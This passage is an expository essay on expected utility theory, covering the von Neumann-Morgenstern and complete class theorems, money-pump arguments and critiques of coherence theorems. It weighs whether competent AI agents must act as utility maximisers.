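# Worlds without utility maximisers: mathematical constructions and what they show about the scope of utility-based agency

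## What maximising a utility function means, and how a world could lack it

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of a choice. The expected utility of a choice is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility. Economists use the theory to predict behaviour, philosophers to work out what a rational person ought to do, and artificial intelligence researchers to define what a well-designed agent would do. A common working assumption in all three fields is that a competent agent, whatever it wants and however it works inside, will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

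Theorists have also built mathematical environments in which this assumption fails. Some contain no best choice. In others, the weighted average does not exist, no single number can express what the agent wants, or the agents that survive are not the ones that maximise. How much these examples prove depends on what "maximises a utility function" means, because on one reading every possible agent does.

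### An umbrella and a forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She doesn't want to carry it on a dry day, but she would rather carry it than get wet.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
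| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The possible weather, the two actions and the outcomes they lead to make up an environment. The weather is its hidden state, since the walker cannot control it or see it when she chooses. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are her prior, which she assigns to the hidden states before observing anything. The numbers in the cells are her utility function. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

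Most environments also supply observations. Suppose the walker first hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. She now needs a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history of observations and actions. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the same definition, with histories that grow step by step. Always taking the umbrella still yields 5, and never taking it still yields 4. If she takes it exactly when the forecast is for rain, she carries it with probability 0.56, gets soaked with probability 0.12 and walks dry without it with probability 0.32, for an expected utility of 0.56 × 5 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.32 × 10 = 6. Doing the opposite yields 3.

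Choosing by coin toss cannot raise the expected utility above 6. Expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities, as *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out. A randomised policy's expected utility is therefore a weighted average of the deterministic policies' expected utilities, and can at most equal the highest of them.

A policy is a maximiser if, for some prior and some utility function on a stated domain, no available policy has higher expected utility. The domain is the set of things the utility function assigns numbers to, in this case the three outcomes. Following the forecast is a maximiser for the prior in the table. Always taking the umbrella is also a maximiser, but for a different prior. A walker who starts out 90% sure of rain still thinks rain about 69% likely after a dry forecast, so does best to carry the umbrella.

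Which choice maximises expected utility depends on more than how the outcomes are ranked. In the case without a forecast, changing the utilities from 0 (wet), 5 (encumbered) and 10 (free) to 2, 4 and 8 keeps the ranking the same. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the better choice changes from taking it to leaving it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified what in the walker's preferences determines which set of numbers is right.

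### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started in 1944 from preferences and derived the numbers. Take a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over them, and a preference relation ranks lotteries: L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, gives the four conditions, or axioms, of the theorem in words. In symbols they come to this:

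- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between M and a mixture that gives L with probability p and N with probability 1 − p.
- Independence: for any third lottery N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same thing into both sides changes nothing.

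If a preference relation meets all four conditions, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any real b.

The proof constructs the utility function by giving the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. By continuity, each outcome in between has some p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing the lottery's place in the agent's ranking. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance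 of the best is the original lottery's expected utility. An agent who prefers the best outcome to the worst will prefer whichever gamble has the larger chance of the best, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

This explains why the advice flipped. With the numbers 0, 5 and 10, carrying the umbrella is halfway up the scale, so the walker is indifferent between carrying it and an even gamble between staying dry without it and getting wet. With 2, 4 and 8, carrying it is only a third of the way up. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome. Since 0.4 is less than 1/2 but more than 1/3, leaving it is worse than carrying it under the first set of numbers and better under the second.

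Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, so an agent whose preferences violate even one has no expected-utility representation. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay that disputes how much such results show about competent agents, relies on this converse. Whether violating an axiom harms the agent is a separate and disputed question.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both prior probabilities and a utility function from preferences over acts, but he had to assume that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with an act that would have to bring total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

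### Behaving as if, and computing

The theorem concerns an agent's choices, not the process that produces them. Someone who takes an umbrella on grey mornings out of habit, without ever calculating an expected utility, may still make exactly the choices that calculation would give. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) places the utility function outside the agent, as part of the designer's problem. An agent that contains an explicit copy of the function is one of many possible designs.

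Some defenders of the theory want to conclude that an agent who can be represented as a maximiser really has the beliefs and desires in the representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this step the Reality Condition. It reports that several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, object that the same preferences also fit a representation in which the agent has incoherent degrees of belief and does not maximise expected utility. One reply is to define having a utility function as having preferences that match it, but defenders would then have to show that describing the agent as a maximiser explains more than the rival descriptions do.

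Behaviour rarely fits only one description, even among tidy ones. Suppose a walker without a forecast takes her umbrella. She may assign utility 0 to getting wet, 5 to carrying the umbrella and 10 to staying dry without it, and think rain 60% likely. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5, and leaving it is worth 4. But her utilities may instead be 2, 4 and 8, and she may think rain 70% likely, in which case taking it is worth 4 and leaving it 3.8. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model of the world with a goal.

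Computing utilities is neither necessary nor sufficient for maximising them. *Unsuccessful agents*, a short piece on the definition of agency, considers a working utility-maximisation algorithm in an environment where it cannot optimise anything, and argues that it should still count as an agent. The definition of a maximiser given above concerns only behaviour, and the mathematical constructions challenge the behavioural version of the assumption.

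### A utility function for any policy

A well-known weakness of the behavioural version is that any agent can be written as a utility maximiser, as Dewey (2011) showed in *Learning What to Value*. For a deterministic policy, the construction defines utility over complete histories, which record everything the agent observed and did. A history has utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise.

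An agent that follows the policy produces only histories worth 1, whatever the hidden state, so its expected utility is 1 under every prior. No history is worth more than 1, so no policy does better, and any policy with some chance of departing from the prescribed actions does strictly worse. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a version that assigns utility 1 to each step at which the agent does what the policy prescribes. The result is a little weaker for randomised policies. If we assign 1 to histories made up only of actions the policy has some chance of taking, the policy has expected utility 1, but so does every other policy that keeps to those actions. Because expected utility is linear, a randomised policy can at best tie with other policies.

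In the textbook example of irrational preference, an agent owns item A and 100 pennies. It will pay a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A. After three trades it has A again and 97 pennies. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

Whether a utility function fits this agent depends on the domain.

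If utility depends only on which item an agent holds, a utility maximiser cannot be willing to pay for each of the swaps A for B, B for C and C for A. That would require u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which is impossible.

If we assign utility to the item and the money together, the trades require (B, 99) to rank above (A, 100), (C, 98) above (B, 99), and (A, 97) above (C, 98). These four pairs are all different, so the rankings are consistent. The contradiction returns only if we also assume that the agent prefers more money to less when the item is the same, because then (A, 100) must rank above (A, 97). Without that assumption, an observer can describe the agent as preferring to have less money.

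Now suppose that utility is assigned to whole histories, and that the agent earns a penny per step so that it can keep trading forever. If the history in which it accepts every swap has utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the unique optimal policy is to go round the cycle forever, paying a penny for each swap. The same behaviour can be optimal when utility is assigned to pairs of item and time step, a much smaller domain. If B is the best item to hold at steps 1, 4, 7, C at steps 2, 5, 8, and A at steps 3, 6, 9, and so on, an agent that accepts every swap always holds the item it most wants at that step.

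### Whether the question is empty

If every policy maximises some utility function, then "all competent agents maximise utility" has no content and "no agent here maximises utility" is false, so debating either claim can seem pointless.

If a utility function can be any function over complete histories, a world without utility maximisers is impossible, because Dewey's construction works in any environment that has policies. Shah applies this to arguments that infer an agent's character from its coherence. His examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both count as expected utility maximisers, but neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, and there is no particular way to exploit either. The construction also has no predictive value, because writing down the function requires already knowing what the agent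 will do in every situation.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and the pursuit of goals. Another reply, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also grants that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals.

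I think critics can fairly say that the emptiness view doesn't account for the step from one domain to all domains.

The cycling agent has no utility function over items, and if it likes money, it has none over items and money either. Dewey's construction contradicts neither of these mathematical facts. Once we specify the domain of the utility function, we can prove or refute the claim that "no agent here maximises a utility function". The toy coherence theorem, a small result supporting maximisation, uses final states as the domain.

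Fixing the domain is a substantive assumption, though, and needs its own defence. Shah observes that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, that utility over snapshots of the world leaves out things we care about, and that an agent need not value only snapshots. Someone who cares about keeping promises may value two worlds differently even if they end up exactly alike.

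A constant utility function values everything equally, so every policy maximises it on any domain. A claim that an agent maximises utility therefore rules something out only if it also fixes some of the agent's preferences, such as a preference for more money, or specifies the utility function outright.

### Three ways of failing

With the domain and those preferences fixed, maximisation can break down at three different points.

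A world can lack utility maximisers because no utility function represents its agents' preferences. An agent whose preferences cycle violates transitivity. An agent that cannot rank some pairs of options, and does not regard them as equally good either, violates completeness. An agent for whom the smallest chance of a gain in safety outweighs any saving in cost violates continuity.

A utility function can also exist but have no maximum, or have an undefined expectation. In *The Number Choosing Game*, a player names any finite number and receives that much utility, so she could always have done better by naming a larger one. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under certain assumptions about the agent's beliefs, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. Neither problem arises in the setting of *A Formal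 Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which has finitely many actions, finitely many possible percepts (observations with their rewards) and discounting of later rewards. Every environment in that setting has an optimal deterministic policy, so a world without one must lack at least one of those conditions.

Finally, maximisers may exist but differ from the policies that avoid domination or survive selection. One policy dominates another when it does at least as well in every hidden state and better in at least one. Suppose the walker is certain of rain and owns two umbrellas, a light one worth 5 in any weather and a heavy one worth 5 in rain and 4 in dry weather. Both have an expected utility of 5 under her prior, so taking the heavy one maximises expected utility even though taking the light one dominates it.

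### Three claims of different strength

A construction can support any of three claims about an environment, and they are easy to run together.

The existence claim is that some undominated policy is not a maximiser. Suppose the original walker, with her utilities of 0, 5 and 10, has a third option, a poncho worth 3 in rain and 6 in the dry. Neither alternative dominates the poncho, since it beats the umbrella on dry days and beats taking nothing on wet ones. But no prior makes it the best choice, because the umbrella is better if the probability of rain is above 1/3, and taking nothing is better if it is below 4/7, so at least one of them is always better than the poncho. The example fails if the walker can randomise. If she takes the umbrella with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, she expects 3.5 in rain and 6.5 in the dry, which dominates the poncho. An existence claim can therefore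 depend on which policies the environment makes available, and even where it holds, most competent agents might still be maximisers.

The selection claim is that no maximising policy survives whatever process removes policies from the environment, whether bankruptcy, competition or reproduction. If a dress code at the start of the trail excludes everyone without a poncho, then every walker on the trail follows a policy that no prior recommends under the listed utilities. As in the earlier dispute over domains, one can reply that a walker who wants to get onto the trail should count admission among the outcomes, in which case the poncho may well be her best choice.

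The universal claim is that no available policy is a maximiser. It entails the selection claim, because all survivors are available policies. It doesn't entail the existence claim, which requires an undominated policy. In the number game, with utility fixed as the number named, the universal claim is true because no choice is a maximiser, but the existence claim is false because every choice is dominated by a larger one.

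## The case that competent agents end up maximising utility

Most people who expect competent agents to maximise utility argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will, in some situation, give up something it wants and get nothing for it, and that competent agents don't do this. Omohundro (2007) said in the *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* that an agent which does not behave like an expected utility maximiser is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit".

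The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem alone doesn't establish that competent agents end up maximising utility, because it assumes axioms about preferences and doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating them. Omohundro accepts this in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Because it is hard to show that an AI system with a complicated history obeys a list of axioms, he recast the arguments to show what a system loses when it breaks them. Results of this kind are called coherence theorems. Arbital's online reference article *Coherence theorems* gives their general form: if no consistent preference ordering fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy.

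Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest informal case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argues that a large family of separate theorems supports expected utility and that no rival framework has comparable support. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, turns the argument into a prediction that AI systems with high general ability will behave as if maximising expected utility.

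### Paying to go round in a circle

Omohundro's example is a driver who would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. He drives round and round, using up time and energy for nothing.

The agent in the textbook money pump loses money in the same way. It pays a penny for each swap of A for B, B for C and C for A. If it starts with A and 100 pennies and the trader keeps offering swaps, after 100 trades it has B and no pennies. It could have had B and 99 pennies by stopping after the first trade.

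This pump needs each of the three preferences to be worth at least a penny, but Yudkowsky's version requires this of only one. His diner pays a penny to switch from mushroom pizza to pineapple, then switches for free from pineapple to onion and from onion back to mushroom, so he ends up with his original pizza and one penny less. If someone doubts that the agent minds losing money, Yudkowsky answers that the penny can stand for time, which an effective agent could have used to get something else it wanted.

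A more serious worry is that the agent takes each offer without looking ahead. Suppose it knows that the three offers are coming, and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards. If it held C, it would pay to get A, so trading B for C would leave it with A and 97 pennies. It prefers B and 99 pennies, so it would refuse that trade. The first trade is therefore safe, because the agent pays one penny for B and then stops.

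Decision theorists have a pump for this agent too. The trader again announces three offers, but now accepting any of them ends the session:

1. Pay a penny and keep A.
2. Swap A for C, free.
3. Swap A for B, free.

At the last offer, the agent would take B because it prefers B to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with B, so it would take C, which it prefers to B. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with C, and it prefers A to C by more than a penny, so it pays a penny and ends up with A and 99 pennies. Refusing all three offers would have left it with A and 100 pennies. An agent could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse every offer, but it would then have to turn down B at the last offer while preferring it to A.

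A similar money pump works when one of the three preferences is an exact tie. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C and 100 pennies, it pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. The trader then offers C plus one penny for A. Since the agent regards A and C as equally good, it prefers C with the extra penny, so it accepts and ends up with C and 99 pennies. If the agent instead cannot rank A against C, it need not prefer C plus a penny to A. The defence of incomplete preferences starts from this difference between being indifferent and being unable to rank.

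### From trades to prices and probabilities

Avoiding cycles in its preferences gives an agent at most a ranking of outcomes. To get numbers, Yudkowsky looks at rates of exchange. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She gave four apples for each orange she acquired, but got only two and three apples for the oranges she gave up. If she values apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges.

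The resource need not matter for its own sake. Another of his characters, a hospital administrator, cares only about the number of lives he saves and has three ways to spend money:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 (expected) |

If he pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, no single price per life fits his choices. He could have saved 103 lives instead of one and had $890,000 left. An administrator whose choices can't be improved in this way behaves as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would never name one. Yudkowsky adds that the rule is only approximate when options are large compared with the budget, because the administrator may be unable to afford a good option.

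When outcomes are uncertain, the argument also needs the independence axiom. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. These preferences are a version of the Allais paradox, and no utility function fits both. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $1 million has utility 1, the first preference requires the utility of $5 million to be less than 10/9, and the second requires it to be more.

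Yudkowsky turns the conflict into a money pump. A switch starts at A. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails she gets whatever the switch selects: a certain $1 million at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch there. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she is a penny worse off on heads and two pennies worse off on tails.

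She can avoid the money pump by choosing B before the toss and sticking to it. She has then paid one penny for a gamble she preferred. The pump works on people who decide again after the toss. Yudkowsky also grants that someone may value the feeling of certainty itself, and that expected utility theory does not account for this. He doubts that a minute of that feeling is worth much when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

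The same test applies to the weights that people put on uncertain events. Someone who gives heads a weight of 60% and tails a weight of 70% will value a bet that gives 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails at 1.04 apples. They will therefore trade a whole apple for the bet, although it is certain to give them only 0.8.

Yudkowsky describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real one.

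### The complete class theorem

Wald, a statistician, studied rules for acting on data. His theorem takes the payoffs as given and derives the prior. The cleanest version assumes finitely many hidden states, actions and possible observations, a known chance of each observation in each state, and a fixed numerical payoff for each action in each state. (Wald used losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.) The agent may randomise, and a policy's score in a state is its average payoff there. Under these assumptions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected payoff for some full-support prior, meaning one that gives every hidden state a probability above zero.

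The walker's umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. She now has a third option, a light raincoat. She has no forecast yet.

| | Rain | Dry | Best when the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 5 | at least 3/4 |
| Raincoat | 4 | 8 | between 1/3 and 3/4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | at most 1/3 |

None of the three options dominates another, and each is best for some prior. The theorem also covers mixtures. Tossing a coin between the umbrella and the raincoat averages 4.5 in rain and 6.5 in dry weather, and ties for best when the probability of rain is exactly 3/4. Tossing a coin between the umbrella and nothing averages 2.5 in rain and 7.5 in dry weather. No prior makes that mixture best, and the raincoat dominates it.

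The geometry of the proof is easiest to see with two states, where each policy is a point with its payoff in rain on one axis and its payoff in the dry on the other. Because the walker can randomise, the available points fill the triangle between the three actions. The undominated points lie along two edges of that triangle, from the umbrella to the raincoat and from the raincoat to nothing. For any given prior, points with the same expected payoff lie on a line, and these lines are all parallel. They are parallel to the first edge when the probability of rain is 3/4, and to the second when it is 1/3.

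With more states, let r be the list of an undominated policy's scores in each state. The lists that beat r in every state form a convex region, and so do the lists that available policies achieve. These regions don't overlap because the policy is undominated, so a flat surface through r separates them. None of the surface's coefficients is negative, because if one were, raising the score in that state far enough would move a list that beats r to the wrong side. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives a prior under which no available policy has a higher expected payoff than the undominated one.

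This still allows the prior to give some state probability zero. The finite version rules that out by linear programming. Since r is undominated, no available list that is at least as good as r in every state has a higher total. The duality theorem then gives each state a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that, among all available lists, r maximises the sum over states of (1 + λ) times the score. These weights are all at least 1, so dividing them by their sum gives a prior that gives every state positive probability.

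Conversely, a policy that maximises expected payoff under a full-support prior is undominated. Any policy that dominated it would do better in some state and no worse in the rest, and so would have a higher expected payoff under that prior. The heavy umbrella could count as best only because its owner gave dry weather zero probability, which a full-support prior rules out.

Suppose the walker now hears the forecast that is right 80% of the time. If she takes the umbrella when it forecasts rain and nothing when it forecasts dry weather, she scores on average 0.8 × 5 = 4 in rain and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 in the dry. This dominates always wearing the raincoat, which scores 4 and 8. A walker who starts out 60% sure of rain and updates by Bayes's rule would do the same, because a forecast of rain raises her probability of rain to about 86%, above 3/4, and a dry forecast lowers it to about 27%,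 below 1/3. The theorem therefore supports updating on evidence as well as maximising, and it involves no trader.

### What the theorem takes for granted

A policy's score in a state is a single number, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that cannot rank some of its outcomes. Scoring a randomised policy by its average payoff also assumes part of the conclusion. If a walker dislikes gambling and the payoffs don't already reflect that, the walker has no reason to value a coin toss between two actions at the average of their scores.

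The theorem also assumes that the agent can randomise. The poncho is not an exception, because although no prior made it best, it was undominated only as long as the walker could not decide by tossing a coin.

The agent also chooses only once. A plan for responding to a forecast counts as a single choice, because the walker can settle the whole plan before she hears the forecast. But she may no longer want to carry it out when the time comes, as the player with the switch discovered.

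Finally, the finiteness conditions matter. If the available scores form a quarter of a disc instead of a triangle, a policy at the end of the arc can be undominated yet best only for a prior that gives one of the two states zero probability. Other versions of the theorem replace finiteness with conditions that keep the set of scores closed and bounded. Without any such condition, the theorem fails entirely for some infinite games.

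Even when every condition holds, the theorem does not specify a prior. The walker may take the umbrella because she thinks rain is 80% likely or 99% likely, and neither estimate has to be accurate.

### Choosing where to end up

The toy coherence theorem uses no money, traders or probabilities. Time runs in steps up to a last step T. At each step the agent knows which state it is in and takes an action that determines the next state. Value depends only on the final state. A policy prescribes an action for every state and time. It is optimal if, from every state at every time, it leads to the most valuable final state still reachable.

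If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that trivial case. They are the ones whose choices contradict each other in loops that connect all the final states.

A policy reveals a preference for x over y if, from some state and time, it ends in x although it could still have reached y. The policy is optimal for a given set of values exactly when x is worth at least as much as y in every such case. If an optimal policy also reveals a preference for y over x elsewhere, x and y must have equal value. All the states in a longer loop, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, must also have equal value. When loops connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if they all have the same value.

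Suppose instead that loops do not connect all the final states. Put final states in the same group if some loop connects them. There are at least two groups, and the preferences between them never run in a circle, because a circle would have merged those groups into one. The groups can therefore be ranked so that the preferred one is always higher. If each final state's value is its group's rank, the values are not all equal and the policy is optimal for them, which completes the proof.

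Omohundro's driver fits the setting if at each step he can stay put or go to either of the other two cities, and his policy is always to move to the next city in his circle. One step before the end, he goes from Palo Alto to San Francisco although he could have stayed in Palo Alto. From Berkeley, he goes to Palo Alto although he could have gone to San Francisco. These choices imply opposite preferences between Palo Alto and San Francisco, and the other two pairs of cities give the same contradiction. His policy is therefore optimal only if it makes no difference where he ends up. Showing this doesn't require charging him a fare. A driver who heads for Berkeley from everywhere reveals no such contradiction, and his policy is optimal if Berkeley has the highest value.

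This answers the objection that nobody in real life will bother to run a money pump. The driver's behaviour is contradictory when he has several destinations to choose from, and people face choices like that in ordinary life without a trader.

The toy theorem depends on the ban on earlier rewards. Suppose the final values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent also earns 2 at each step where it follows its policy. Departing from the policy even once loses at least 2 and gains at most 1 at the end, so any policy, including the driver's, is optimal under rewards built this way from it. Dewey's utility function over histories similarly makes every policy optimal. The toy theorem has content because it concerns agents that work towards a later result. An agent that fits only the trivial values must get whatever it wants from the steps along the way.

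A nearly optimal policy can be inconsistent only in choosing between final states of nearly equal value. If the policy always comes within a small margin ε of the best final value, two final states that it chooses between inconsistently can differ in value by at most ε, though these differences can add up along a chain of such pairs.

The theorem requires knowing what the policy would do from every state, including those the agent never visits. A single journey reveals only a preference for its final state over the others, which an observer can always explain by giving that state the highest value. The setting also leaves out uncertainty. If the agent did not know which state it was in, the proof would fail, and a fuller theorem would have to derive the agent's probabilities as well as its values.

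### Pressure towards coherence

The causal version of the argument adds that wasteful behaviour has consequences that might make agents more coherent, since a proof that the behaviour is wasteful does not by itself stop it. AI Impacts distinguishes three ways this could happen: an agent may notice and correct its own inconsistency, its designers or a selection process may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete the inconsistent one.

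Omohundro relies mainly on self-correction. He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards. The basic resources are space, time, matter and free energy. He gives the example of a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in the bumper of his family's car, mistaking it for a rival. He argues that if the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that cause trouble, whereas a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to look for the rest in advance. Omohundro concludes that self-improvement will push almost any system, whatever its original design, towards the rational agent of economic theory. Omohundro (2008) goes further and expects such systems to write their goals down as explicit utility functions.

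That goes further than the theorems support. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecasts, argues that being exploitable does not directly imply that an agent will be driven to become a maximiser. It also notes Omohundro's admission that real agents can be only approximately rational.

Levine's restatement of the argument relies on competition, which does not require the agent to notice anything. An agent with intransitive preferences pays to go round a cycle of trades and ends up poorer, so over time competition may select for agents that a maximising model describes well, even if nobody designed them that way. For AI, he adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, so an explicit objective is present from the start. But he also warns that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own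 goal, and that exact maximisation assumes unlimited computing power.

The causal argument can answer the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts imagines a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays a dollar more than at the start and cannot use the classes. If the assistant is actually driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, which it weighs differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though a preference for exactly this sequence of purchases would also fit its behaviour. In that case, both the assistant and whoever built it have a reason to change how it chooses.

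AI Impacts also expects the change to be modest. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some peculiar sequence of red and blue balls. If so, becoming coherent makes agents better at pursuing roughly the goals they started with.

Nobody has measured how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts concedes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though it notes that engineers can alter machines much faster than evolution alters people. The pressure also depends on the cost of repair. An agent that goes through a full cycle of penny trades ten times a year loses 30 pennies, so it does better to leave the cycle alone if finding and fixing it costs more than that. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*,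 the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices could thwart. Some possible systems may have no such preferences, and so face no pressure at all.

I think the causal version is the most relevant to real agents and the least secure, because it depends on how often agents are exploited and how much they lose when they are.

### What a counterexample would have to do

Each argument excludes something different, so a world without utility maximisers can defeat one and leave the others standing.

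A counterexample to the money-pump argument would be a world containing an agent with cyclic preferences that never ends up with less than it could have kept. Foresight alone will not protect the agent from a trader who can choose the order of the offers. The agent would have to never meet such traders or their natural equivalents, or be willing to act against its preferences at some point. An agent that lacks a utility function because it cannot rank certain options does not refute this argument, which concerns only cycles and ties, but it does challenge the broader conclusion that competent agents maximise utility.

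No world that meets the conditions of the complete class theorem can refute it. If states, actions and observations are finite in number, payoffs are fixed and randomisation is free, the existence claim (that some undominated policy is not a maximiser) is false. The universal claim (that no policy is a maximiser) is also false, because one of the finitely many unmixed policies must have the highest expected payoff under any given prior. A construction therefore has to drop a condition, and how interesting it is depends on whether real agents lack that condition too. The poncho example drops randomisation, but a walker with a coin can easily randomise by tossing it. A world in which every policy is dominated does not contradict the theorem either, because the theorem applies only to undominated policies.

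The toy coherence theorem is also sound as mathematics, so an objection has to target its use of final states. A strong counterexample would be an agent that clearly works towards distant results and achieves them, but whose choices no ranking of final states can explain. Someone who cares about keeping her promises could be such an agent. A defender can respond by defining utility over a larger domain, but the theory then rules out fewer policies.

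The argument from pressure claims a tendency, so a single undominated policy that is optimal under no prior does not refute it. A counterexample has to concern survival. It could be a world in which agents that fit no utility function last as long as maximisers because their choices never lead to losses, or one in which the losses are real but too small to justify a repair. The most damaging counterexample would be a world whose own process of competition or reproduction removes every maximiser, since that would contradict the selection claim itself.

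## The case that agents can do without complete preferences

An agent that cannot rank two options, even as equally good, violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern completeness axiom, but its preferences contain no cycle or tie for a trader to exploit. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that such an agent can always avoid dominated policies, and that nobody has proved otherwise.

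### What the cited theorems leave out

Thornley disputes the claim that coherence theorems show that any agent that does not maximise utility is liable to follow dominated policies. He traces this claim through some fifteen years of writing on AI. He checked the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them has that conclusion.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not involve domination, and neither do the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments are about degrees of belief. The Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but someone can pass that test with any preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with dominated policies, but it assumes payoffs that already rank every outcome.

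The remaining arguments are money pumps. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers one for each of the four axioms, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the pump for completeness fails, the other three don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences either. According to Thornley, Omohundro missed this problem because he assumed that preferences without cycles must rank all options.

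Many of the replies were about the title. One reader compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem can fail. For that reader, any proof that agents who follow certain principles have a certain property counts as a coherence theorem. Thornley is willing to give up the label, because the argument for maximisation would still lack a premise it needs. He claims that an agent can lack a utility function and still not follow a dominated policy in any possible situation, which is stronger than the familiar point that money pumps may be rare in practice. To prove this, he needs only one kind of agent that fits the description.

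### Gaps and ties

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, so having to choose one doesn't make its preferences complete. The test is whether slightly improving one option makes the agent prefer it. Someone offered two pots of ten dollar bills won't mind which they get, but if either pot gains an eleventh bill, they will take that one. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, yet adding a dollar to the egg might not give them one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A utility function cannot represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher one.

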